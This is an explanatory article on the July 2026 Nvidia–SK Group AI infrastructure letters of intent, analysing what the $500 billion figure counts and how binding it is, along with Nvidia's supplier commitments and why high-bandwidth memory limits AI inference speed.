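# The $500 billion Nvidia and SK Group AI infrastructure partnership of July 2026

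## What did Nvidia and SK Group announce?

On 24 July 2026, at a summit in San Francisco, the American chip designer Nvidia and the South Korean conglomerate SK Group announced plans for an artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure partnership that they valued at more than $500 billion. They signed letters of intent, which state what the parties plan to agree and usually do not bind them to the main commercial terms. Under the plan, SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, would supply Nvidia with memory over the long term and develop new generations of it with Nvidia. SK Telecom, the group's telecommunications company, would build a data center of up to 2 gigawatts in South Korea and equip it with Nvidia's computing systems.

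In its press release on the deal, Nvidia (2026) wrote that SK Telecom's data center will run on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 computing platform, with memory from SK hynix. Nvidia is therefore both SK hynix's customer and SK Telecom's supplier, and some of the memory that leaves Korea for Nvidia's systems would return in the equipment that SK Telecom installs.

### The companies and their parts in the plan

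Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the main seller of graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which most large AI models are trained and run. A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Video games needed this to draw images, and it later proved to suit the arithmetic of AI models too. Vera Rubin combines Nvidia's Rubin GPUs with its Vera central processors. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, still runs the company.

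SK Group, chaired by Chey Tae-won, is South Korea's second-largest conglomerate, with more than 175 affiliates and over 100,000 employees. One affiliate, SK hynix, makes flash storage and DRAM, the fast working memory of computers. Nvidia most wants its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the GPU so that data moves between the two very fast and the GPU spends less time waiting. Vera Rubin uses the HBM4 generation. Huang said in June that SK hynix had been Nvidia's largest memory partner and would remain so (Nam, 2026, *SK, Nvidia form ‘long-term' partnership for chip design, AI infrastructure*).

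SK Telecom is a mobile operator that wants to become an AI infrastructure company. Its revenue was about 4.5 trillion won (roughly $3 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *[컨콜 종합] SKT "AIDC 2029년 가동 목표⋯5G SA는 12월 상용화"*. In November 2021, it spun off its stake in the memory business into a separate company, SK Square, according to Morningstar's *SK Telecom Co Ltd*. SK hynix's memory earnings therefore do not flow to SK Telecom, which has to find its own money for the data center.

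Nvidia calls such a data center an AI factory. A conventional data center stores files and runs all kinds of software, while an AI factory is built to train and run AI models, according to Digital Today. Its product is tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model takes in and puts out. SK Telecom plans to build on DSX, Nvidia's reference design and software for AI factories, which covers the computing equipment, the facility and its operation.

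Builders measure these sites in electrical power because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Naver, the Korean internet company, is expanding a data center whose 200 megawatts Nvidia equated with roughly 100,000 GPUs. At that ratio, 2 gigawatts would support about a million. According to The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026), a South Korean presidential official gave figures of 5 gigawatts and 2 million GPUs for all the data centers that Korean and foreign companies agreed to pursue that day, which works out to 800,000 GPUs for 2 gigawatts. Nvidia and SK published no GPU count of their own. The data center that SK Telecom is already building in the city of Ulsan is to have 100 megawatts, a twentieth of the new plan's upper limit.

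On the data center part of the announcement, SK Telecom's Korean-language release, *SK, 美 실리콘밸리서 글로벌 빅테크와 AI 인프라 협력 확대* (2026), adds that the operator is to receive next-generation GPUs from Nvidia and "pursue investment cooperation" with it. The phrase suggests that Nvidia might invest in the project as well as sell to it, but SK did not say who would invest, how much, or in what.

Neither company said how the $500 billion is split between memory and data center or how many years it covers. They also gave no prices, no site, and no quantities of memory or GPUs. At a meeting shortly before the summit, Huang told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that the partnerships would represent "over $500 billion of business together", but The Korea Herald noted that he did not explain the calculation or the period. The figure is therefore the partners' own valuation of business they intend to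 do, and nobody outside the two companies can check it against an order or a budget.

On the same day, Nvidia was more specific about Naver, naming the location (Naver's GAK Sejong data center), the capacity and a third partner, the Canadian investment manager Brookfield. Naver was expanding an existing data center, while SK Telecom was at a much earlier stage. Less than three weeks before the summit, SK Telecom (2026) had listed site selection, power supply and the search for large anchor tenants among the things it still had to consider for its data center program. The July announcement names no site, most likely because SK Telecom had not settled on one.

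### From 50,000 GPUs to 2 gigawatts

The July deal enlarged a nine-month-old plan. On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in Gyeongju, South Korea, Nvidia (2025) announced that SK Group was building an AI factory with more than 50,000 GPUs and expected to complete the first phase by late 2027. SK, which had long sold memory to Nvidia, would also become a large buyer of Nvidia's processors. The group planned to use much of the computing capacity itself for chip design, simulations of SK hynix's factories, and AI agents for more than 40,000 employees. Outside organizations could also rent capacity.

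SK was one of several Korean buyers at that point. The plan was part of a package of more than 260,000 Nvidia chips for South Korea, in which the science ministry, Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor Group also took part. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025) noted that Nvidia disclosed no financial terms. On memory, the October announcement covered only joint development of HBM and its successors, with no commitment on supply.

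Chey and Huang discussed their plans for AI infrastructure at a meeting in Taiwan on 1 June 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *SKT, 엔비디아와 '풀스택 AI 클라우드' 협력*. A week later, they announced two agreements in Seoul.

One announcement was a multiyear technology partnership between Nvidia and SK hynix. Nvidia (2026) wrote that the two companies would develop memory together for four product lines: Vera Rubin, the Vera central processor, personal computers with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, and Jetson Thor, a computer for robots. Nvidia also said the agreement would support supply, because advanced memory takes a long time to develop and needs costly factories. The bigger change was that SK hynix would be involved earlier. According to Nam, it had previously made HBM to Nvidia's specifications, but would now work on the memory from the planning stage of each new Nvidia platform. This is valuable to a supplier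 because a rival that sees the design later has less time to match it. Huang spoke in Seoul of "securing a long-term agreement", but the companies gave no volumes or sums for it.

In the other June agreement, SK Telecom would build what Nvidia (2026) described as a "gigawatt-scale AI Cloud" in Korea, with the first AI factory to open in 2027. An AI cloud is a group of AI factories whose owner rents out GPU computing. Unlike in October, SK Telecom would now build for paying customers across Korea, and later perhaps elsewhere in Asia, with more capacity than SK's own companies could hardly be expected to use. Edaily reported that the two partners intended to use the first factory to test how to govern and operate the cloud before scaling it up, and SK Telecom would start with Blackwell, the GPU generation before Rubin, and move to Vera Rubin afterwards.

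Later that month, the South Korean government presented three "megaprojects" in chips, data centers and robotics, with Samsung and SK companies as the main investors. SK Telecom followed on 5 July with a program for up to 15 gigawatts of data centers, including a cluster of more than 2 gigawatts in the southeast of the country, starting in Ulsan. This cluster may well overlap with the 2 gigawatts in the Nvidia deal, but the companies did not connect the two in their July announcements.

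The 24 July announcement changed the data center's description from "gigawatt-scale" to "up to 2 gigawatts". As the trade publication Converge Digest pointed out, it also specified the main components, Vera Rubin systems with HBM4 from SK hynix. If the ratios from Naver and the government hold, 2 gigawatts would mean roughly sixteen to twenty times as many processors as the 50,000 GPUs of October. SK described the new memory agreement as a follow-up to the June technology partnership, and said the agreement gives Nvidia a stable supply and SK hynix a base for growth. The $500 billion figure, backed by a letter of intent, was also new, since neither of the June announcements seven weeks earlier had included a dollar figure.

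SK made other agreements on the same trip that are not part of the Nvidia partnership. SK hynix and Microsoft agreed to work toward long-term supply of server memory. SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI company Anthropic, which is to take part in SK Telecom's Korean data center projects. SK Telecom also discussed wider cooperation with Amazon Web Services, its partner in Ulsan.

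### Where the accounts differ

Reports of the deal disagree on several points, most of which have simple explanations. Most of the differences in dates come from the time difference between California and Seoul. The summit took place in California on Friday 24 July, and when Nvidia posted its summary at 10:10 that evening, it was already Saturday afternoon in Seoul. SK therefore dated its release 25 July, while Nvidia's has the 24th in the dateline and the 25th at the top of the page. Similarly, Nvidia's June announcements have 7 June in their datelines, while the Korean press dated them Monday 8 June. Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*, put the signing on a Thursday, which is wrong in both time zones.

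Sources differ on the venue. SK placed the summit at the Fairmont hotel, while Nguyen (2026), in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, an article on the South Korean presidency's website, placed it at The Midway, an events venue. Nvidia's hour-by-hour account includes both venues, with Lee receiving Huang at the Fairmont before the summit at The Midway. A news agency's photo caption also places Chey and Huang at The Midway, posing after the signing.

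Nvidia's announcement described the data center's size inconsistently, as "up to 2 Gigawatts" beneath the headline and "2-gigawatt" in the summary. It also described the June plan as one for 2 gigawatts, although in June Nvidia had promised only "gigawatt-scale". SK's Korean text has "up to 2GW", and The Asia Business Daily also gave 2 gigawatts as the maximum in *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership*. The figure is best read as a maximum, and SK Telecom could build much less without departing from what it announced.

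The sources conflict more seriously over the nature of the deal. Kim (2026) wrote in *SK Forms 1,100 Trillion Won AI Memory and Factory Alliance with NVIDIA* that SK would invest over $500 billion in infrastructure with Nvidia, and the article's photo caption calls the document a memorandum of understanding. Both companies called it a letter of intent. That difference is small, because neither kind of document usually obliges anyone to buy or build. The word "invest" is a bigger problem, because the $500 billion includes memory that SK hynix will sell to Nvidia. SK receives the money for that memory, so the whole sum cannot be SK's investment.

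Larger totals also circulated that weekend. The $750 billion in some headlines includes SK's agreements with Microsoft and others as well as the one with Nvidia, and the South Korean government's figure of $950 billion also covers other Korean companies.

The 2027 date applies to the first AI factory, which SK Telecom and Nvidia had described in June as a trial. The companies never said that 2 gigawatts would be running by then. According to SK's release, SK Telecom will build and open its AI factories in stages from 2027. Data centers of a gigawatt or more are due later. In its 5 July program, SK Telecom planned to open 5 gigawatts in stages from 2029, and on 4 November its chief financial officer, Park Jong-seok, narrowed the start to the second half of that year.

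## What does the $500 billion count, and how firm is it?

Most of the $500 billion is probably for memory that SK hynix would sell to Nvidia over about five years. Perhaps a fifth would be for SK Telecom's data center. Nvidia has probably contracted for some of the memory already, but it does not disclose how much. As of July, almost all of its reported commitments to all suppliers ended by January 2029, about halfway through the five years.

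### Three totals from one summit

The Nvidia partnership was the largest item in a bigger package. Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's chief of staff for policy, told reporters in San Francisco that Korean memory makers and American technology companies had agreed to "pursue cooperation" worth $950 billion. According to Gulf News' *Samsung, SK hynix clinch $950 billion AI chip deals with Nvidia* (2026), he divided the sum into $750 billion for SK hynix and $200 billion for a memorandum of understanding between Samsung Electronics and the American chip designer Broadcom, both over five years. AsiaOne's *South Korea's SK Hynix, Samsung Elec sign $1.2t partnership* (2026) draws on the same briefing, and the $1.2 trillion in its headline is the $950 billion converted into Singapore dollars.

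Edaily reporter Kim split SK's $750 billion into more than $500 billion with Nvidia and $250 billion with Microsoft, Anthropic and others. *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, also includes the Nvidia partnership in the $750 billion.

| Amount | Parties | Subject | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $500 billion | SK Group and Nvidia | Memory, and a data center of up to 2 GW | Letters of intent |
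| About $250 billion | SK Group with Microsoft, Anthropic and others | Server memory, data center projects | Supply agreement (Microsoft), memorandum (Anthropic) |
| More than $200 billion | Samsung and Broadcom | Memory and chip manufacturing | Memorandum |
| **About $950 billion** | | | |

If the $500 billion is part of a five-year total, it presumably also covers five years. Nvidia and SK did not state a period in their announcement.

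Sources disagree about what the $750 billion is for. The presidential adviser described all of it as memory that SK hynix would supply to American companies, but Nvidia and SK's joint press release applied the $500 billion to the data center as well as the memory. TrendForce listed the $750 billion as memory supply and noted that the Nvidia part also involves data centers. It also wrote that the data center plans from the summit, about 5 gigawatts in all, were separate from the $950 billion. These statements conflict if SK Telecom's 2 gigawatts are among the 5, as they presumably are.

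The adviser may have said "memory" because memory makes up most of the money. The companies' description deserves more weight, since the $500 billion is their own valuation. Anthropic's memorandum with SK may also support their description. It concerns SK Telecom's data centers, so if it contributes to the $250 billion, as Edaily reported, SK's $750 billion cannot be memory alone. Microsoft's agreement is about memory. It covers supply, and Microsoft and SK hynix also plan to develop memory for AI workloads and set new standards for it after trials in working servers. Neither the government nor SK gave separate figures for Microsoft and Anthropic.

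### Money in both directions

Nvidia both buys from SK companies and sells to them, so payments would run both ways. SK Telecom would also pay builders, equipment makers and power suppliers for the rest of the data center. The $500 billion appears to be the gross total of all these payments.

If Nvidia bought $400 billion of memory and SK Telecom spent $100 billion on the data center, the headline total would be $500 billion, but no company would receive that much. SK hynix would receive $400 billion, and Nvidia would receive less than $100 billion. SK Group as a whole would receive at least $300 billion more from Nvidia than it paid Nvidia, before the cost of making the memory, but SK Telecom would not share in that surplus.

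A gross total can also count some memory twice. SK hynix sells a stack of HBM4 to Nvidia, which puts it beside a Rubin GPU and sells the finished system to SK Telecom at a price that includes the memory. If the partners added the full price of the data center to the full value of the memory supply, the $500 billion includes that stack twice.

The overlap is probably small. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the three months to 26 July, so it spent about $25 to produce every $100 of goods it sold. Even if SK Telecom spent the whole $100 billion of this example on Nvidia systems, they would cost Nvidia about $25 billion to produce, and memory would be only part of that cost. At that margin, double counting could inflate the $500 billion headline figure by at most 5%.

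SK's own investment would fall well short of the $500 billion that some reports gave. In this example, it would spend about $100 billion on the data center. SK hynix would also have to invest in factories to make the memory, which arguably belongs in the total. *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026), by two analysts at S&P Global's Visible Alpha unit, reported that SK hynix expected capital spending in the high 40 trillions of won for 2026, somewhat over $30 billion. Five years at that rate would come to roughly $160 billion. Adding the data center brings the total to about $260 billion, a little over half the headline figure. The five-year sum could be higher because SK hynix is raising its spending, but many of those factories would serve other customers or make flash storage.

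### A worked estimate

On the technology site Tom's Hardware, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership*, had the announcement under the line "A lot of money, little to no details." A rough split between memory and data center is still possible. What follows is an estimate, and it rests on four assumptions:

- SK Telecom builds the full 2 gigawatts, and the $500 billion includes the whole cost.
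- Each gigawatt costs $50 billion, including the Nvidia systems.
- Everything else is memory, which Nvidia buys in equal amounts over five years.
- A dollar is worth about 1,467 won, the rate at which Edaily converted $750 billion into 1,100 trillion won.

The cost per gigawatt is the weakest of these, because neither company has published one. If 2 gigawatts hold 800,000 to a million GPUs, $50 billion per gigawatt comes to $100,000 to $125,000 per GPU, including its share of the building, networking and cooling. In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of a tenant's obligations on 4.25 gigawatts at a site in Ohio, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is indirect, because the guarantee covers only defined parts of the lease and power payments over 20-year leases, not the full cost of a site with its computers.

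On these assumptions, the data center costs $100 billion, which leaves $400 billion for memory. Spread over five years, the memory spending is $80 billion a year, or about 117 trillion won.

Ansari and Kyal put SK hynix's HBM revenue from all customers at 9.4 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 37.6 trillion. Under the estimate, Nvidia alone would buy about three times as much per year. SK hynix's total revenue was 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter. If sales continued at that pace, Nvidia's purchases would make up 28% of them.

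The table repeats the calculation for other costs. The first row covers the case where the adviser was right and the whole $500 billion is memory.

| Assumed cost per gigawatt | Left for memory | Memory per year | Multiple of SK hynix's HBM revenue (second-quarter rate) | Share of its total revenue (third-quarter rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all memory) | $500 billion | $100 billion | 3.9 | 35% |
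| $30 billion | $440 billion | $88 billion | 3.4 | 31% |
| $50 billion | $400 billion | $80 billion | 3.1 | 28% |
| $80 billion | $340 billion | $68 billion | 2.7 | 24% |

The uncertainty about building costs matters little, because memory makes up about two-thirds of the total even at $80 billion per gigawatt. Whether the adviser's $750 billion was all memory cannot be determined from the same arithmetic. If it was, it would come to 220 trillion won a year, just over half of SK hynix's revenue at the third-quarter pace, which is a lot but not impossible.

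One way Nvidia's purchases could reach three times SK hynix's present HBM revenue is by including other kinds of memory. The partnership covers "next-generation AI memory, including HBM", and the June agreement extended to memory for Nvidia's central processors and for personal computers. Ansari and Kyal put SK hynix's second-quarter DRAM revenue at 58.3 trillion won, less than a sixth of it from HBM. The estimated purchases come to about half of SK hynix's total DRAM revenue at that rate.

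Memory prices may be another reason the total is so large. SK hynix's DRAM revenue had risen by 240% in a year, and pricing was the main driver of its earnings, according to Ansari and Kyal. TrendForce expected contract prices for server DRAM to rise by another 13 to 18% in the third quarter. If Nvidia and SK valued five years of supply at mid-2026 prices, their total was much larger than it would have been for the same number of chips at prices from a year earlier. If memory turned out on average 25% cheaper than the partners assumed, the estimate would fall by $100 billion even if Nvidia bought just as many chips.

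Judging by Nvidia's accounts, the figure also seems to depend on growth. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Its cost of revenue was therefore about $29 billion, or $117 billion at an annual rate, including chip manufacturing, assembly and memory from every supplier. Spending $80 billion a year with SK hynix alone would equal more than two-thirds of that annual cost. Nvidia could hardly start at that level, so its purchases would have to begin lower and end higher. Its revenue had doubled in the previous year, so such growth is conceivable, but reaching the partners' total would depend on how long it continues.

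### What the letters of intent bind

A letter of intent usually leaves the main commercial terms to a later contract, called the definitive agreement, but the parties often make a few side promises binding, such as confidentiality or a period of exclusive negotiation. In a dispute, a court would judge whether the letter is binding by its wording and the parties' conduct, not by its title alone, and a letter that fixes all the main terms may bind them like any other contract.

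Nvidia and SK have not published their letters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the letters include a minimum purchase, a deadline for the definitive agreements, or a penalty for withdrawing. It is also unclear how the partners divided the subject among the letters. If SK hynix and SK Telecom signed separate ones, the memory supply could go ahead without the data center.

SK hynix told readers at the foot of the July press release not to rely on any part of it for "any contract, commitment, or investment decision". It also said it had no obligation to update its expectations unless the law required it. Nvidia classed its expectations for the partnership with SK Telecom as forward-looking statements under US securities law. This invokes a "safe harbor" rule, which protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits when a forecast made with proper warnings turns out to be wrong.

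Companies attach these disclaimers to almost every announcement, including announcements of signed contracts, so they are no evidence that Nvidia or SK doubts the plan. They would make it hard for shareholders who bought because of the $500 billion to sue if the business did not materialize. But they apply only to the press release, and the partners' obligations to each other depend on the letters.

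Nvidia gave investors a more direct warning in its quarterly report, filed on 26 August, saying that its preliminary arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements". The warning follows a passage about memorandums with financial firms that hope to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That sum is separate from the SK figure, but the warning also covers "other preliminary arrangements", which would naturally include letters of intent.

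TrendForce took a similar view of the whole $950 billion, calling it a framework for cooperation that makes future demand easier to foresee. Its analysts wrote that the amount the companies realize will depend on how much customers buy, at what price, and whether the new chips pass customers' tests and reach mass production. They also expected customers to seek new terms on volumes, prices and delivery if AI spending fell short. The companies would still have to negotiate how a finished memory contract handles such requests, because a letter of intent doesn't settle that.

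### How the OpenAI letter of intent turned out

Nvidia had announced a similar plan before. On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was to run on Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026.

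Nvidia and OpenAI did not reach the definitive agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that in early December Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference in Arizona that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage. Two months later, in Taipei, Huang said the $100 billion "was never a commitment." He explained that OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and that Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Later in February the two companies dropped the framework and settled on a $30 billion equity investment, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

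Within five months, the investment had shrunk to less than a third of the announced maximum. A year after the letter of intent, Nvidia was still backing a multi-gigawatt plan for OpenAI, but through lease guarantees and on a later schedule. Under the Ohio guarantee of August 2026, Nvidia will pay part of what OpenAI owes, up to the $105 billion, if OpenAI defaults on its leases there. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in stages as the landlord completes nine phases of construction, the first of which Nvidia expects in its fiscal year 2029. They end early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating.

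One case is weak evidence, and the SK deal differs from it. Nvidia would have invested the $100 billion in a customer, but it would spend most of the SK total on memory, a component it cannot do without. TrendForce expects HBM and server DRAM to stay scarce longer than flash storage, where it thinks supply could overtake demand in the second half of 2027. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia has its own reasons to turn the memory letter into contracts.

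The data center resembles the OpenAI plan much more closely. It depends on a customer that must first find a site, electricity and a great deal of capital, and Nvidia may invest in it. If the $500 billion shrinks the way the $100 billion did, the data center is more likely to be cut first. Because it is the smaller part, losing it could reduce the total less than a fall in memory prices would.

### What Nvidia has committed to since

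Nvidia reports its total supply and capacity commitments, which are what it has agreed to spend with suppliers in future, but it does not report its purchases from SK hynix separately. The total is an upper limit on the firm part of the memory deal.

The commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and then to $119 billion in April. By 26 July, two days after the summit, they had reached $279 billion. Jon Peddie Research (2026) reported that Kress attributed the last increase "primarily" to memory.

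An increase of $160 billion in one quarter, mostly for memory, means Nvidia did far more than sign letters of intent that summer. SK hynix, its largest memory partner, probably accounts for a good part of the increase, though Samsung and the American company Micron also make HBM. A contract may also be behind the increase. On 8 June, the day Huang and Chey appeared together in Seoul, 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례* that Nvidia had concluded a two-year long-term agreement (LTA) for memory with SK hynix. Nvidia itself had called the June deal only "multiyear".

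The timing of the commitments fits a contract of about two years better than one of five. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, and its July schedule looked like this:

| Period | Supply and capacity commitments, all suppliers |
|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 | $6 billion |
| Fiscal 2031 | $5 billion |
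| Fiscal 2032 and later | $1 billion |

About 96% of Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers fall due by January 2029. If a five-year deal began in July 2026 and spending were even, Nvidia would spend $200 billion on SK hynix's memory in the second half of the deal, from January 2029 to mid-2031. Nvidia had committed only $12 billion to all its suppliers combined for that period and beyond. Its commitments for the earlier years are also too small. In fiscal 2028, the estimated $80 billion for SK hynix would leave only about $7 billion of the $87 billion committed for Nvidia's other suppliers.

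Nvidia noted that in some cases it can cancel, reschedule or adjust the agreements that make up the $279 billion before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. That total also pays for manufacturing, so it can't all go to SK hynix. Even if it did, $221 billion of the $500 billion would still be uncommitted.

The total has continued to rise since then. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Nvidia's commitments at $390 billion, or $540 billion including its commitments to customers. Some of the increase may come from SK hynix, but the public figures do not list its share separately.

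Even less information is available about the data center. When Nvidia summarized its quarter for investors in August, it listed the partnerships with SK Telecom, Naver and Brookfield together, as AI infrastructure "at gigawatt scale". It listed SK hynix in a separate item about the June technology partnership. Nvidia gave no dollar figure in either item, although it had announced the $500 billion only a month earlier.

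In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang, who had presented the valuation to President Lee, had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Kress became interim chief executive. Huang's departure does not cause the letters to lapse, but the plan is not yet binding, so its progress depends on whether management still wants it. Huang and Chey had negotiated much of it in person.

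Nvidia and SK do not appear to have announced a definitive contract by early December 2026, though they may have signed one privately. On 17 November, Nvidia (2026) published expanded supply commitments with six partners, which did not include SK hynix. This is only weak evidence that there is no contract, because the announcement covered substrates, packaging, wafers and assembly, and included no memory makers.

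Nvidia's supply plan with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which chips sit, is further along than its plan with SK hynix. Kinsus agreed to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level. Nvidia identified the campus in Taoyuan and said production would start in the second half of 2027, with the full increase targeted for the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia and SK Group have given no comparable quantity, factory or delivery date for SK hynix's memory. If they sign a five-year supply contract with fixed purchases, it should appear in Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2030 and 2031, which in July came to only $11 billion.

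## Why does Nvidia need so much of SK hynix's memory?

Nvidia's GPUs can calculate much faster than they can fetch data. When an AI model writes an answer, its speed usually depends on how quickly the GPU can read the model from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the number of people the GPU can serve at once depends on how much HBM it has. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, and none of them can expand production quickly. Nvidia therefore has good reason to reserve memory years ahead and to help design it.

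### Why memory limits the speed of AI

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which it learned in training. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU multiplies and adds using these weights. Only a small fraction of them fit on the chip itself, so the GPU has to read them from HBM again for each token. It also reads the stored context, or KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation so that the GPU doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with every token.

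Nvidia called this generation phase "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" in a July 2026 description of the Rubin GPU. When reading a user's prompt, by contrast, the GPU has all the tokens from the start and can process them together, so one pass through the weights serves thousands of tokens and calculation is usually the limit. Nvidia added that memory matters more for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, because they spend more of their running time generating tokens.

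For a single user, a simple division gives the upper limit:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM4 and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to Nvidia's current specifications. If it runs a model with 200 billion weights, all of them active, and stores each in 4 bits (half a byte), the weights take up 100 GB. If a long conversation adds 10 GB of context, the GPU has to read 110 GB for every token, which limits it to at most about 175 tokens per second (19,200 / 110). Real systems are slower because they never use the full bandwidth. Operators can exceed the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass.

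The processor could handle far more tokens per second than the memory allows. Each weight requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 400 billion operations. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. That would be enough for 87,500 tokens per second, or 500 times the memory limit. With a single user, the processor would be idle nearly all the time.

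Operators reduce the waste by batching. The GPU reads the weights once and uses them to produce a token for each of several users. But each user's context is different, so the GPU still has to read every context.

| Users served at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 GB | 175 | 175 |
| 4 | 140 GB | 137 | 550 |
| 16 | 260 GB | 74 | 1,180 |
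| 18 | 280 GB | 69 | 1,230 |

With 16 users, the GPU produces almost seven times as many tokens as with one, but each user gets them at less than half the speed. Memory capacity limits the batch to 18 users, because the weights and 19 contexts would exceed 288 GB. If each conversation needed only 1 GB, the GPU could serve 188 users and produce about 12,500 tokens per second in total, still only a seventh of what its processor could calculate.

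Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides many of the weights into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. This reduces the data read from memory per token, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need any expert. It also makes batching less effective, since different users' tokens often use different experts. Operators spread such models over many GPUs. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs and has 20.7 TB of HBM4 with a combined bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s.

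Nvidia has also begun to sell a partial alternative to HBM. Its Groq 3 LPX racks use processors that keep model data in memory on the chip, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less. Nvidia projects that adding these racks to Vera Rubin racks will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for models with trillions of weights. But the LPX racks work alongside Rubin GPUs, which still need HBM.

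### How HBM is built

A processor can read memory faster if there are more connections between them or if each connection carries data faster. HBM relies mainly on the number of connections. An ordinary memory module connects to the processor over a few dozen data lines on a circuit board, while a single stack of HBM4 has 2,048. Circuit boards have no room for that many, so HBM has to sit within millimeters of the GPU. The short distance also saves power.

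SK hynix begins with DRAM wafers, discs of silicon that each hold hundreds of chips, or dies. It etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, will carry data and power between the dies once they are stacked. SK hynix then grinds the wafer down from the back to a few dozen micrometers, thinner than most human hairs. This exposes the ends of the vias and keeps the finished stack low enough to fit beside the GPU.

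The base die, at the bottom of the stack, passes signals between the DRAM layers and the GPU and helps to test and repair the stack. It stores no data. SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E. It turned to TSMC for HBM4 because TSMC's logic-chip processes allow faster and more efficient circuits than DRAM processes do. TSMC is the Taiwanese contract chipmaker that also makes Nvidia's GPUs. SK hynix and TSMC formed their formal technical alliance in 2024, according to Blackwood's *SK Hynix bets HBM, wins Nvidia jackpot*.

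SK hynix stacks the DRAM dies on the base die with small solder bumps between the layers. It heats the stack to melt the solder and join the layers, then fills the gaps with a liquid resin that hardens and helps carry heat away. After testing, the stacks go to TSMC for packaging. TSMC mounts them next to the GPU on a layer with very fine wiring that connects the two, and places the assembly on a substrate that links it to the rest of the computer.

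The industry standards body JEDEC has been working on a version of HBM4 that would need less of this advanced packaging. According to a release on Business Wire, this version uses the same DRAM dies but a different base die, which has fewer external connections and so can sit on an ordinary substrate. This could relieve a shortage of packaging capacity, but it would not increase the supply of DRAM.

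### HBM4 compared with HBM3E

HBM4's main advance is its wider interface, which has 2,048 connections, twice as many as HBM3E. According to another Business Wire release, JEDEC's standard allows up to 8 gigabits per second per connection, which comes to about 2 TB/s per stack. The standard also divides the interface into 32 independent channels, up from 16 in HBM3, so the GPU can make more separate requests at once. The maximum capacity is 64 GB per stack (James, 2025).

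Nvidia uses less than that maximum. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, a Rubin GPU has eight twelve-layer stacks of 36 GB each. That totals 288 GB, the same as the previous generation's Blackwell Ultra with HBM3E, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra With Next-Gen Vera CPUs*.

| | Blackwell Ultra (HBM3E) | Rubin (HBM4) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per stack | 1,024 | 2,048 |
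| HBM per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth per GPU | About 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | About 36 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |

In July, Nvidia described Rubin as having up to 22 TB/s of bandwidth, which would require nearly 10.7 gigabits per second on each connection, a third more than the HBM4 standard's 8. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia had asked memory makers for these speeds to catch up with the MI450, a GPU from its rival AMD. The makers were struggling to deliver them, and SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to reach closer to 20 TB/s. It also considered Micron effectively ruled out as a supplier of Rubin's HBM4, which would leave Nvidia with SK hynix and Samsung.

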